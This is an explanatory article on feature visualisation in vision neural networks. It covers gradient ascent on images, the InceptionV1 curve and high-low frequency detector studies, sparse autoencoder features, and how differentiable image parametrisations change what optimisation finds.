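# Differentiable image parametrisations as a check on feature interpretations in vision models

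## Units, features and images made by optimisation

Feature visualisation is a way of studying an artificial neural network by making images that strongly activate one part of it. It is mainly used on vision models, which take an image as input and compute something from it, such as the name of the object shown. A researcher who suspects that some part of the network detects dog faces can start with an image of random noise, gradually adjust it to increase that part's output, and look at what appears. A face would support the suspicion, while a patch of fur without a face would count against it.

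The numbers adjusted to make such an image can be its pixel values or any others from which a function produces an image. That function is the image parametrisation. The method uses calculus to find which way to adjust the numbers, so the function must be differentiable, meaning roughly that a small change in the numbers produces a small, calculable change in the image. The choice of function also determines which images are possible and which are likely, so it affects what a researcher may conclude from the result.

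### From pixels to activations

Many of the classic results concern InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presented it under the name GoogLeNet. It set the state of the art in the 2014 ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The model is small and old by today's standards, but its layers are easy to describe.

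The input image is a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 150,528 numbers. The first layer takes a window of 7 by 7 pixels, multiplies its 147 numbers by 147 learned weights, and adds up the products and a constant. The result, with negative totals replaced by zero, is called an activation. The layer then shifts the window by two pixels and repeats the calculation with the same weights, until it has covered the image and filled a grid of 112 by 112 activations. The set of weights is called a filter, and its grid of activations is called a channel. The first layer has 64 filters and so 64 channels.

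Later layers repeat the operation on the previous layer's channels. Occasional pooling steps shrink the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Layer 3b, still fairly early, has 480 channels on a 28 by 28 grid, or 376,320 activations per image. At the top, the network averages each of 1,024 channels into one number, and a final set of weighted sums turns these averages into 1,000 class scores.

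A unit is the part of the network a researcher has chosen to study. It may be a neuron, which in a convolutional network means one channel at one position, or a whole channel, such as channel 55 of layer 4e, written 4e:55. It may also be a direction, which is a weighted combination of the channels in a layer. The direction's activation is the dot product v·h, where v lists the weights and h lists the layer's activations at one position. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed, as a deliberately speculative claim, that the meaningful features of a network are directions, with single neurons as a convenient special case. An interpretation is a hypothesis about what activates a unit. For example, *Zoom In* interprets a family of units in layer 3b as detectors of curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation.

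### Following the gradient

Every operation between the pixels and a unit is a multiplication, an addition, or a simple choice such as "keep the largest", and all of these have derivatives at almost every point. The chain rule therefore gives the derivative of the unit's activation with respect to each pixel value, that is, how fast the activation would change if that value increased slightly. Together, these derivatives form the gradient, which has the same shape as the image. Software computes it by backpropagation, working back from the unit through the layers. Training a network also uses backpropagation, but, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains, training adjusts the weights, whereas here the weights stay frozen and the input changes.

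For a first-layer unit the answer is almost trivial. Before the cut-off at zero its activation is a = w·x + b, where x is the image window and w the filter, so the gradient is w whatever the image. Gradient ascent just paints the filter. A unit one layer further up has an activation of the form a = Σ vᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), where σ is the nonlinear step applied to each first-layer total, and its gradient is

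∂a/∂x = Σ vᵢ σ′(wᵢ·x) wᵢ.

This is a mixture of first-layer filters, and the proportions depend on the current image. If σ replaces negative totals with zero, σ′ is 1 for filters that are active on this image and 0 for the rest, so only the active ones contribute. Each change to the image can switch filters on or off, and that is why the procedure has to go in small steps and recompute the gradient every time:

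1. Fill the image x with random noise.
2. Run the network on x and read off the unit's activation a.
3. Backpropagate from a to get the gradient ∂a/∂x.
4. Take a small step uphill, x ← x + η ∂a/∂x, where η sets the size of the step.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the activation no longer rises much or after a fixed number of rounds.

When the image is parametrised as x = g(θ), the chain rule extends the gradient from the image to the parameters θ, and step 4 updates θ instead of the pixels.

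Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) described this method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* and named it activation maximization. After every step, they also rescaled the image to the average norm (overall magnitude) of the images in their dataset. Without such a limit, the activation can rise simply because the contrast does. On larger networks this limit is not enough, because plain ascent tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but is unrecognisable to people. Later researchers therefore added priors, constraints or penalties that favour some images over others. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert ran 2,560 steps per image and randomly shifted, scaled and rotated the image slightly at each step.

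### Which number to maximise

Maximising a unit's activation can mean maximising a single neuron or a whole channel. A neuron in a convolutional network depends only on a limited patch of the image, so maximising it leaves the pixels outside that patch unchanged. Maximising a channel means maximising the sum or average of its activations over all positions, so the pattern that activates it can appear anywhere in the image, often many times. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* were made by maximising channels.

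An image meant to represent a whole class can be optimised for either the class's score or its probability. The network computes a score sₖ, known as a logit, for each class k, then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). The probability of "banana" rises if the banana score rises, but also if the scores of the other 999 classes fall. An image optimised for the probability may therefore succeed by lowering the other scores. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better-looking images by optimising the score. They gave the effect of the other classes as the standard explanation, but left open the possibility that the softmax function is simply hard to optimise through.

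Visualising a direction requires its own objective. *Probing the Probes* (2025) studies concept vectors, which are directions that researchers compute to represent a named concept such as "boat" or "horse". It maximises v·h/‖h‖, where v is the concept vector and h is the activation vector. Dividing by the length of h favours activations that point along v over activations that are merely large. The resulting images exaggerated features related to the concepts, although some were hard to interpret.

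### Photographs and heat maps

An alternative to optimisation is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. These dataset examples are realistic because they are photographs, and they are often varied. A researcher can also look at lower-ranked photographs to see what activates the unit only moderately.

The photographs that most strongly activate a unit may not show which feature it responds to, because features often occur together in the world. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues gave the example of dog eyes, which usually occur with dog faces, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). Suppose a unit's nine top photographs all show dogs looking into the camera. The unit may respond to the whole face, an eye, a dark wet nose or the fur, and each interpretation fits all nine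 photographs equally well. More photographs of the same kind would not help. An image of an eye without a face would, but an ordinary photograph collection may have very few of those. Gradient ascent can produce one because it adds whatever raises the activation and does not require the rest of the dog to be present.

In 2009, Erhan and colleagues encountered practical problems in interpreting a unit from its top images. They saw no principled way to decide how many to keep, work out what the images had in common, or tell which part of each one had mattered.

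An attribution method estimates how much each region of a given image contributed to a unit's activation. Many such methods use the same gradient as feature visualisation, but they leave the image unchanged and return a heat map. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) proposes a typical version. It averages the gradient of the unit's activation over each channel of an earlier layer, sums the channels weighted by these averages, and takes the absolute value of the sum at each position. High values mark the regions that most affected the activation.

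The place where a unit is most active can be a poor guide to what activates it, especially in vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other through self-attention. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found a feature whose most active patches suggested that it responded to open mouths. Attribution showed that it also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better description. Inserting the patches picked out by attribution into images controlled such features more effectively than inserting the most active patches. But attribution still needs a supplied image. If no photograph in the collection separates the eye from the face, a heat map can suggest which of them mattered but cannot show how the unit responds to an eye alone.

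Most careful work uses both photographs and optimised images to study a unit. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the trade-off between them. A search through photographs can only return what the collection holds, which may activate the unit weakly, while optimisation reaches high activations with images unlike anything in nature.

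### From digit networks to DeepDream and InceptionV1

In 2009, Erhan and colleagues studied networks that were tiny by later standards, with three hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on 12-by-12 patches of natural images. They started the ascent for each unit from nine different noise images and were surprised to find that most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. The pattern for one unit also tended to leave the other units fairly inactive. The finding of one pattern per unit did not carry over to InceptionV1, where *Feature Visualization* shows several visibly different images for some units.

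The method reached a wide public in June 2015 through *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). They turned noise into recognisable bananas, provided they required neighbouring pixels to correlate as they do in photographs. Their images for "dumbbell" were flawed but more instructive, because muscular arms kept appearing along with the weights. They guessed that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. If so, the photographs that scored highest for that class would also have shown arms, and a researcher could easily have taken the arms for background.

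The same post described a variant, which became known as DeepDream, that starts from an existing picture and amplifies whatever a whole layer already responds to, so that clouds turn into birds. It maximises the sum of the layer's squared activations. The resulting images give an impression of the layer's general level of abstraction more than they test any one interpretation.

*Feature Visualization* turned these experiments into a working method in 2017. It compared the priors then in use and included an appendix of images for every channel of the network. Three years later, Olah and colleagues used optimised images as one of seven lines of evidence that the curve detectors in layer 3b detect curves.

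### Sparse autoencoders and transformers

Some units are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated kinds of image. Unit 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Many researchers now look for directions that are easier to interpret by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them at or near zero. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the encoder turns the 768 activations x for one image patch into 8,192 numbers z = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and a decoder rebuilds x from z. Training minimises the error of the rebuilt activations plus a penalty λ times the average size of the entries of z. The penalty encourages the autoencoder to use few active entries for each patch. Each entry is a sparse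 autoencoder feature. Because the encoder is differentiable, like the vision model, gradients can pass from a feature back through both networks to the image, and gradient ascent can change the image to increase that feature's activation.

Flovik started from noise and optimised images for features of ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier. For one feature, circular shapes appeared first, followed by objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) used optimised images to check features of a network trained on over 100,000 microscope images of neurons grown from the cells of Parkinson's patients and healthy people. The optimised images matched structures a biologist would recognise, such as mitochondria clustered around the nucleus.

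*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) directly compares sparse autoencoder features with ordinary channels in an attention layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Optimising an image for one raw channel gave a jumble of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. Optimising for feature 9984 gave coloured strokes from top left to bottom right in every run that started from an image the generator had made with the feature artificially amplified. Other starting images ended in noise. The feature's dataset examples had no object or texture in common, only a composition along that diagonal, which is easy to miss before seeing the optimised image. The paper compares the images by eye, without a numerical measure of how interpretable they are.

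Zhou and colleagues took 100 features from a convolutional version of DINOv3, a recent general-purpose vision model, and asked raters to score how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. The four human raters gave images from a standard activation-maximisation method an average score of 1.92. Images from the team's own method, which uses a generative model of natural images to guide the search, averaged 2.92 at a similar level of activation.

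Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them*, optimised images for randomly chosen neurons in five transformers that share one architecture but were trained in quite different ways. In all five, early layers mostly gave simple patterns. In late layers, the images for CLIP, which learns to match pictures with text, resembled recognisable things, those for DINOv2 showed complex abstract shapes, and those for the other three models showed mainly textures.

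In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimised images by gradient ascent through a 40-layer transformer and a second model that predicts human brain responses from the transformer's activations. Their images for a brain area that specialises in faces produced a predicted response about four times as high as a photograph of a face did. They took this as a sign that the method yields exaggerated stimuli rather than typical examples of what the area responds to.

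## What it means to say that a unit detects something

"Unit 3b:379 detects curves" could mean that curves activate the unit (causality), that all sorts of curves do (generality), that nothing else does (purity), or that the unit belongs to a set that covers curves at every angle (family). One of these claims can be true of a unit while another is false. The four terms come from a follow-up to *Zoom In*, published the same year by several of the same researchers, which examined ten units in layer 3b of InceptionV1 at length. The team chose curves partly because most researchers accepted that vision networks contain edge detectors but many doubted that they contain detectors for ears or faces, and curves lie in between. Curves are also easy to draw, so a researcher can make test images to any specification.

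### How each claim could fail

The causal claim is that the curve itself raises the activation, rather than something that tends to appear alongside curves. If so, adding a curve to an image will raise the activation, and removing it will lower the activation. Suppose the unit really responded to clock hands, and looked like a curve detector only because clocks are round. A curve without hands would then leave it inactive, and the claim would be false. As with dog eyes and dog faces, photographs may not show one without the other, so constructed or altered images are better evidence.

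Generality means that the unit responds to curves that face roughly the right way, whatever their radius, colour, brightness or texture. A unit that responded only to thin black arcs on white paper would not meet this criterion. The most direct evidence comes from rendered test images in which a researcher changes one property at a time.

A unit is pure if it has no second, unrelated trigger. Unit 4e:55 is not pure because it responds to both cats and cars. A second trigger may be weaker than the first, so a test of purity has to include images that activate the unit only moderately. A large photograph collection is the natural source of such images.

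The family claim is that several units in the same layer respond to the same shape at different angles and together cover the full circle. An angle that no unit covers would count against this claim, as would a neighbouring unit that responds to some other shape. Checking it means running the same images through all the units.

The claim of generality is that most images that fit the description activate the unit, and the claim of purity is that most images that activate the unit fit the description. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates the difference with an imaginary unit that activates only for pets, in a small collection where two of the three activating images show dogs and the third shows a cat. Only "pet" does well on both generality and purity. "Animal" is pure but not general, because it fits all three activating images but many other animals don't activate the unit.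 "Dog" is general but less pure, because every dog activates the unit but a third of the activating images contain no dog.

Checking one side alone has led researchers to overrate units. In 2015 one group counted a unit as an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 photographs that activated it most showed the same kind of object. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested units in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on all 721,536 photographs that it had classified correctly. They measured each unit's hit rate (the share of photographs of the object that activated it above a threshold) and its false-alarm rate (the share of all other photographs that did). Even the most selective units had a poor hit rate, a high false-alarm rate, or both. Supposed object detectors in InceptionV1 had the same weaknesses. These results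 count against calling a unit a "lamp detector", but the unit might still reliably detect something narrower or broader, such as the outline of a lampshade.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that much work on neural networks never makes a falsifiable claim. A vivid picture gives viewers a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful to the network, and they can read into it what they already believed. Their criticism covered optimised images, among other methods.

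### What optimisation produces for the curve units

Every image the researchers optimised for 3b:379 and its neighbours showed a curve at an angle characteristic of the unit. This is their main evidence for the causal claim, because they started from noise and changed it only in ways that raised the unit's activation.

The images also contained features that the hypothesis had not included. The two sides of each curve had bright, roughly opposite colours, which suggests that the units respond more strongly when the colour changes at the boundary. Small lines also stuck out at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers found this "combing" in curve detectors from many networks but could not determine why it occurs. It may be useful, since many important curves have lines across them, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face, or it may be a side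 effect of how earlier layers build a curve detector. Either way, "curve" is a slightly incomplete description of what activates these units, and the optimised images revealed this before anyone thought to test for it.

To test for purity, the researchers optimised batches of images with a diversity term, which rewards the images in a batch for differing from one another. If a unit responded about equally to curves and fur, some of the images should show fur. All of them still showed curves, so a second trigger of similar strength is unlikely. This test could miss a weaker trigger because optimisation favours the strongest responses, so the researchers used photographs to look for one.

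### Photographs from the whole range of activations

Unit 3b:379 is inactive most of the time. Its weighted sum, before the network replaces negative values with zero, averages about −200 across the dataset and is positive in only 11% of cases. Among those cases, stronger activations are exponentially rarer.

The researchers drew photographs at random from each level of activation, including negative ones. The strongest activations came from curves much like the one in the optimised image. Weak activations came from imperfect curves, such as ones that were too flat or slightly rotated. Activations around zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, and the most negative came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the unit's best angle. So the response falls off gradually as images become less like the optimised one, with no sudden switch to a different subject.

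However, many of the top photographs showed clocks, so 3b:379 might have been a clock detector. To rule this out, the researchers traced each activation back one layer. They treated the unit's total as a weighted sum of the activations in layer 3a, so each 3a unit's contribution was its activation times its weight. They then optimised an image, on a transparent background, to activate the 3a units in proportion to those contributions. The resulting image showed the curve in the photograph, such as the rim of the clock.

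One of the researchers also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated the unit. He had sampled equal numbers from successive bands of activation, each 100 units wide, and used four labels:

- a curve, at about the angle shown in the optimised image and crossing most of the picture
- an imperfect curve, with at least one clear defect, such as being too flat or having a corner in it
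- an opposing curve, more than 45 degrees away from that angle
- an unrelated image, with no curve.

The labeller judged the photographs against the optimised image, so the exercise tested whether that image could predict the unit's response to photographs. It mostly did, as the labels separated cleanly by activation, with curves activating the unit most. Some images labelled "unrelated" also activated the unit. When the researchers traced those activations back, they found that many of the images contained faint curves the labeller had missed. After hundreds of images, he had begun to see afterimages of curves and could no longer trust his eyes on the subtle ones.

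The result looks worse once the bands are weighted by how common they are. Strong activations are so rare that they are invisible on a plot of the whole dataset, and most images that would count as curves activate the unit weakly or not at all. At first glance, this is the same low hit rate that Gale and colleagues found for object detectors.

The researchers attribute it at least partly to labelling mistakes and the rarity of clear curves. As an invented example, suppose one image patch in 10,000 contains a clear curve and strongly activates the unit, and the labeller mistakenly sees a curve in 1% of the patches that leave the unit inactive. Since the unit is inactive for 89% of patches, the mistakes would outnumber the real curves by about ninety to one. The researchers had no independent count of the mistakes, so they could not tell how many of these images contained real curves that the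 unit missed. They therefore declined to publish a precision-recall curve, which would plot the share of activating images that show curves against the hit rate.

They instead used a measure that weights each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency. A unit's average activation is the sum of a·p(a) over all levels a, where p(a) is how often level a occurs. An activation of 1,000 that occurs once in 1,000 patches contributes as much to this sum as an activation of 10 that occurs once in ten. They chose this measure because later layers receive the activation itself, so large values affect those layers more. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of 3b:379's average activation.

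That is a small majority for a unit that is supposed to be pure. The researchers attributed the remaining 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the unit by accident. The faint curves they recovered support labelling errors as an explanation. They did not recheck every image in this way, so some of the 45% could still come from a weak second trigger.

### Curves drawn to specification

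Photographs are not labelled with the radius or angle of the curves in them, and clear curves are rare. The researchers therefore wrote a program that draws curves, varied the orientation and curvature in small steps, and recorded the unit's activation for each combination. Neuroscientists have long used simple drawn images like these to study biological vision.

Some of these plain drawings activated the units up to 24 standard deviations above the average activation on the dataset. The drawings that produced the strongest activations were close to the optimised image in both angle and curvature. Filling in the shape or changing its colour made little difference, which supports generality. The units also responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and partially to a straight edge at the right angle. This fits the interpretation, since a straight edge is a curve of infinite radius, but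 it also raises the suspicion that any shape with a suitably angled edge would activate the units.

Corners were a good test of that suspicion, since a corner has two straight edges and no arc. As the researchers rotated a corner, the unit responded weakly whenever either edge lined up with part of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both did, which is when a corner looks most like a curve. When they rounded the corner off in stages, the unit's maximum response rose at each stage, as expected if roundness itself contributes to the activation.

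The same grid of drawings also showed fine streaks in the unit's response. Activation plotted against angle and curvature should form a smooth patch. The patch had the expected overall shape, but changes to a curve that a person could barely see moved the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers called the units fragile and found similar behaviour as early as the edge detectors in the second layer. They expected worse among the far larger number of possible changes to individual pixels. The unit's generality therefore holds across broad changes in a curve but not across some tiny ones. A single drawn curve is weak evidence because a low activation might come from one of the streaks, so it is much safer to test a whole grid.

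### Rotation and the curve family

A tuning curve is a graph of a unit's activation against one property of the image. To make tuning curves for orientation, the researchers took photographs that strongly activated one curve unit, rotated them in steps, and recorded the activations of all the curve units in the layer. Each unit's tuning curve was bell-shaped, with its peak at a different angle. As one unit's activation fell, the next one's rose, so the units seem to respond to rotated versions of the same thing.

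Tests with drawn curves gave more precise results. When the ten units in layer 3b are plotted around a circle by the angle of the curves they respond to, there are two large gaps near the top and smaller ones near the bottom. Other units partly fill these gaps, including "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves at two quite different angles. Strictly speaking, then, the ten units alone do not satisfy the family claim, and the other units look impure.

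In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and tested the resulting features with drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known curve units, and others responded at angles where no single neuron did. The double curve detector 3b:359 split mainly into two ordinary curve features and one remaining double curve feature. Gorton suspected that the remaining double feature was a flaw in the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on active features. As the penalty increased, the double feature weakened and the two single ones grew stronger. So a good part of the double detector's impurity comes from interpreting a neuron as if it were a single feature.

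Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, went further and questioned whether the curve detectors are separate features at all. They used a variant of the sparse autoencoder whose basic elements are small groups of directions, called blocks, in place of single directions. One block stayed active for curves at every angle. As they turned a drawn curve through a full circle, the block's output traced a closed loop m(θ), which they broke down into waves:

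m(θ) = Σ_ω (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ).

Here θ is the curve's angle, ω is the number of times a wave repeats in one full turn, and a_ω and b_ω are fixed vectors. The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The first distinguishes a curve from its upside-down copy, while the second is the same for both. On this account, the network represents a curve's angle continuously, each of the ten neurons responds to a section of the loop, and the gaps are sections that no neuron covers. Fel and colleagues allowed the block 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs, and enough waves can describe any closed loop. The result therefore depends on their comparison with a random baseline, which they report to be very different. If they are right, "3b:379 detects curves at this angle" is still a fair description of the neuron, but the feature belongs to the whole group.

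Curve families also exist in newer architectures. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found sparse autoencoder features in the second layer of a vision transformer that each respond to curves at one angle and together cover the full range of angles.

A tuning curve with a visible peak could still be an accident, especially if a researcher has looked through thousands of units to find it. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, deal with this in a study of how vision transformers respond to gratings, which are patches of parallel stripes. They drew gratings at 36 angles, with five stripe widths and four positions of the stripes. For each unit they computed an orientation selectivity index,

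OSI = |Σₖ r(θₖ) e^{2iθₖ}| / Σₖ r(θₖ),

where r(θₖ) is the response at angle θₖ minus the unit's smallest response at any angle. Each response acts as an arrow whose direction depends on the angle of the stripes. If one angle dominates, the arrows line up and the index is close to 1. If all angles give similar responses, the arrows cancel and it is close to 0. The angle is doubled in the formula because a grating looks the same after half a turn.

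For each unit, Mohan and colleagues kept whichever of the five stripe widths gave the highest index, which by itself raises scores. To measure this effect, they shuffled the angle labels many times and again kept the best stripe width for each shuffle. They counted a unit as selective only if fewer than 5% of the shuffles matched its score. About 5% of units with no real selectivity would still pass, so the proportion of selective units in a layer is informative only when it is well above 5%. Selective units were most common in the earlier layers of most of the models, and the training method affected this pattern more than model size did. A peak for stripes doesn't establish that a unit has a peak for curves, but the same shuffle test would work with drawn curves.

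### Seven arguments for one interpretation

Olah and colleagues had already listed seven arguments that the curve detectors detect curves, and offered the list as a toolkit for studying other units. Four of the arguments are the tests above, and the other three come from the network's weights.

| Argument | What it mainly supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised images show curves | Causality, and purity among the strongest responses | Weaker responses, and how often the unit responds to real curves |
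| Photographs that activate the unit show curves | Purity | Which part of each photograph mattered |
| Drawn curves activate the unit as expected | Generality | Shapes that nobody thought to draw |
| Rotating a photograph shifts the response to the next unit | Family | Which property of the photograph the units share |
| The weights into the unit describe a curve detector | Causality and purity | Many small weights that nobody has explained |
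| Later units use it to build curved shapes | That the network uses it as a curve detector | What else may activate it |
| Hand-set weights reproduce its behaviour | That the explanation of the weights is sufficient | Behaviour outside the images compared |

A curve unit in 3b receives input from smaller, simpler curve detectors in 3a through a 5-by-5 grid of weights. For a 3a detector at the same angle, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the 3b unit adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along the path that a longer curve would follow. Detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights along that path. For units at other angles, the whole arrangement is rotated to match. This calculation of the weights simplifies the network slightly by skipping an intermediate step that sets negative values to zero.

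The curve units feed detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature in the layers above, where one would expect a curve detector to be useful. Leavitt and Morcos pointed out that pictures of single units encourage people to assume that each unit has a well-defined function in the network. But a unit could respond to curves perfectly and have little effect on anything else. The curve units' connections to later detectors address this worry, which none of the four claims covers.

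In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built curve detectors by setting a neural network's weights by hand, following their account of how InceptionV1 detects curves. The hand-made units responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's own did, across a range of radii and angles. This is a demanding check, since a vague or mistaken account of the weights would probably not have produced a working curve detector.

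Unlike the other six, optimised images can show a property that nobody has proposed. A photograph collection is limited to what people have photographed, and a drawing program to what somebody decided to vary. Optimisation revealed combing and the opposing colours. It also takes little effort. The researchers spent months on the curve family, though they said they had understood the basics at first glance from optimised images and photographs. The difference in effort is greater for complex units, because drawing test images for a supposed dog-head detector requires a three-dimensional model of a dog's head, whereas optimisation works exactly as it does for a curve.

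However, the seven arguments are not fully independent, partly because optimised images set the standard for the hand labels and also help to identify the units in earlier layers. The argument from the weights depends on knowing what those earlier units detect, so if optimised images were misleading about layer 3a, the account of layer 3b could be wrong too. The drawn curves are more independent, because the program that makes them does not use the network. Olah and colleagues concluded that the arguments do not fully rule out a rare second trigger. They also proposed testing such accounts by editing the weights between a group of units, since anyone who understands how the group works should be able to predict what will change.

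### High-low frequency detectors

Curves are a feature people expected to find, so they are easy to see in ambiguous evidence. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a feature that nobody expected. Fifteen units in layer 3a of InceptionV1 respond when one side of their patch of the image contains fine detail (high spatial frequency) and the other side is smooth or blurred (low spatial frequency). Each unit responds when the boundary between the two sides is at a particular angle.

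The optimised images showed this contrast for every unit, even when the researchers added a diversity term. The photographs that activated the units most suggest that the units respond to the contrast in detail rather than to the boundary of an object. Many showed a sharp object in front of a blurred background, such as the mesh of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, which would fit either interpretation. But the units also responded to the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, and to the text of a watermark, where the level of detail changes but no object ends.

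The researchers then drew patterns with fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, varying the angle and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded within a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle, as they should if they form a family.

The weights matched too. The inputs to these units fall into two clusters, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones. The weights are positive for one cluster on one side and for the other cluster on the opposite side. The fine-texture cluster also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which may be why the optimised images show only those colours on their detailed side. A viewer could mistake the colours for part of what the units detect, but they probably come from a minor quirk of the earlier layer.

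Later units mostly use the high-low frequency detectors to find the boundaries of objects, and usually respond about equally whichever side has the detail. The first guess confused the contrast in detail that activates the unit with the boundary that the network uses the signal to find. The researchers found similar families in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all about 30% of the way through the network.

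Animal brains may contain something comparable. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons in mice that were looking at photographs and trained a network to predict the responses. They used the network to optimise 20 images per neuron that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping the predicted response at 85% or more of its maximum. When they showed these images to the same mice, the neurons responded 75% as strongly as they did to the single best image.

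For many neurons, one part of the image stayed the same across the set, while the other part showed different patches of a single texture. The changing part had the finer detail in about three quarters of neurons. Ding and colleagues noted how closely the neurons resembled high-low frequency detectors and suspected that they also help to find boundaries. To test this, they took the outlines of birds from photographs and filled the inside and outside with gratings. In the predictive network, 99.1% of the modelled neurons responded most to an image that contained a boundary. At the best boundary, only the frequency of the stripes changed for 39.2% of the neurons, both frequency and angle changed for 38.3%, and only the angle changed for 21.6%. Because of this last group, "high-low frequency detector" would be too narrow a description for the mouse neurons as a group.

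## How the parametrisation changes the image that optimisation finds

Every image that researchers optimised for unit 3b:379 showed a curve. How strongly this supports the curve interpretation depends on what else the procedure could have produced, which the image parametrisation strongly influences. Gradient ascent on the same unit may produce coloured static with one parametrisation and a clean, recognisable pattern with another.

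### Gradients through a parametrisation

As before, let x = g(θ) be the image and a the unit's activation. A small change Δθ in the parameters changes the image by about JΔθ, where J is the matrix of derivatives ∂xᵢ/∂θⱼ, or how fast pixel i changes with parameter j. The activation changes by the dot product of JΔθ with the pixel gradient ∇ₓa. Rearranging that product gives the gradient for the parameters:

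∇θ a = Jᵀ ∇ₓa.

The effect is easiest to see when g is linear, so that x = Aθ for a fixed matrix A, and J = A. A step of size η changes the parameters by ηAᵀ∇ₓa, so the image changes by

Δx = AΔθ = η AAᵀ ∇ₓa.

If the parameters are the pixels, A is the identity matrix and each step moves the image along the pixel gradient. Most other choices of A change the direction of the step.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and A keeps their average but shrinks their difference tenfold. If the pixel gradient is (3, 1), the activation rises three times as fast with the first pixel as with the second. This gradient is the sum of an average part, (2, 2), and a difference part, (1, −1). Multiplying by Aᵀ shrinks the difference part tenfold, and multiplying by A shrinks it tenfold again. The image therefore moves along (2, 2) + (0.01, −0.01) = (2.01, 1.99), and both pixels brighten at almost the same rate.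 A small step in this direction still raises the activation but adds hardly any contrast. Optimisation researchers call this kind of change to the gradient preconditioning.

This A can still produce any pair of pixel values, since a large enough difference in θ makes up for the shrinking. It also leaves every peak of the activation where it was, because Aᵀ∇ₓa is zero only where ∇ₓa is zero. If the gradient keeps pushing the two pixels apart, their difference slowly grows. So A changes the path of the ascent and perhaps which peak it reaches.

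If A removes the difference completely, the two pixels are always equal, and no number of steps can put an edge between them. The ascent stops at the best uniform image, even if an edge would activate the unit more, so a uniform result is no evidence about edges. If A only shrinks the difference, a uniform result is weak evidence that the unit does not respond to edges, because the run may have stopped too soon.

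### Four effects of the choice

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev et al., 2018) lists four reasons why the parametrisation can change the result even when the objective stays the same.

One way the parametrisation can change the result is by making the search easier, which is called preconditioning. "Differentiable Image Parameterizations" gives the example of style transfer, which optimises a picture to combine the content of one image with the style of another. Style transfer worked well with VGG, a classifier from 2014, but consistently badly with other architectures. Optimising scaled Fourier components instead of pixels gave appealing results with a network that had previously failed. The method also transformed the image randomly during optimisation, which not all implementations did, so the parametrisation may not account for all of the improvement.

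The parametrisation also affects basins of attraction. The basin of a local optimum is the set of starting points from which optimisation ends at that optimum. The article illustrates this with the loss L(z) = (z² − 1)², which is lowest at z = 1 and z = −1. Minimising L(x) and L(y) separately from random starting points is as likely to give x and y opposite signs as the same sign.

Now suppose x = u + s and y = v + s, so that both variables share s, and that x starts at 0.5 and y at −0.1. The downhill push on a single variable is −L′(z) = 4z(1 − z²), which is 1.5 for x and about −0.4 for y. Optimised separately, x would go to 1 and y to −1. But s receives the sum of the two pushes, so x changes at a rate of 2 × 1.5 − 0.4 = 2.6 and y at 1.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.7. With small steps, y now rises past zero and ends at 1, like x. The solution (1, −1) still exists and is as good as before, but fewer starting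 points lead to it.

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* made series of images that change gradually from one unit's pattern to another's. The images in each series shared a low-resolution component, which kept landmarks such as eyes in the same place from frame to frame.

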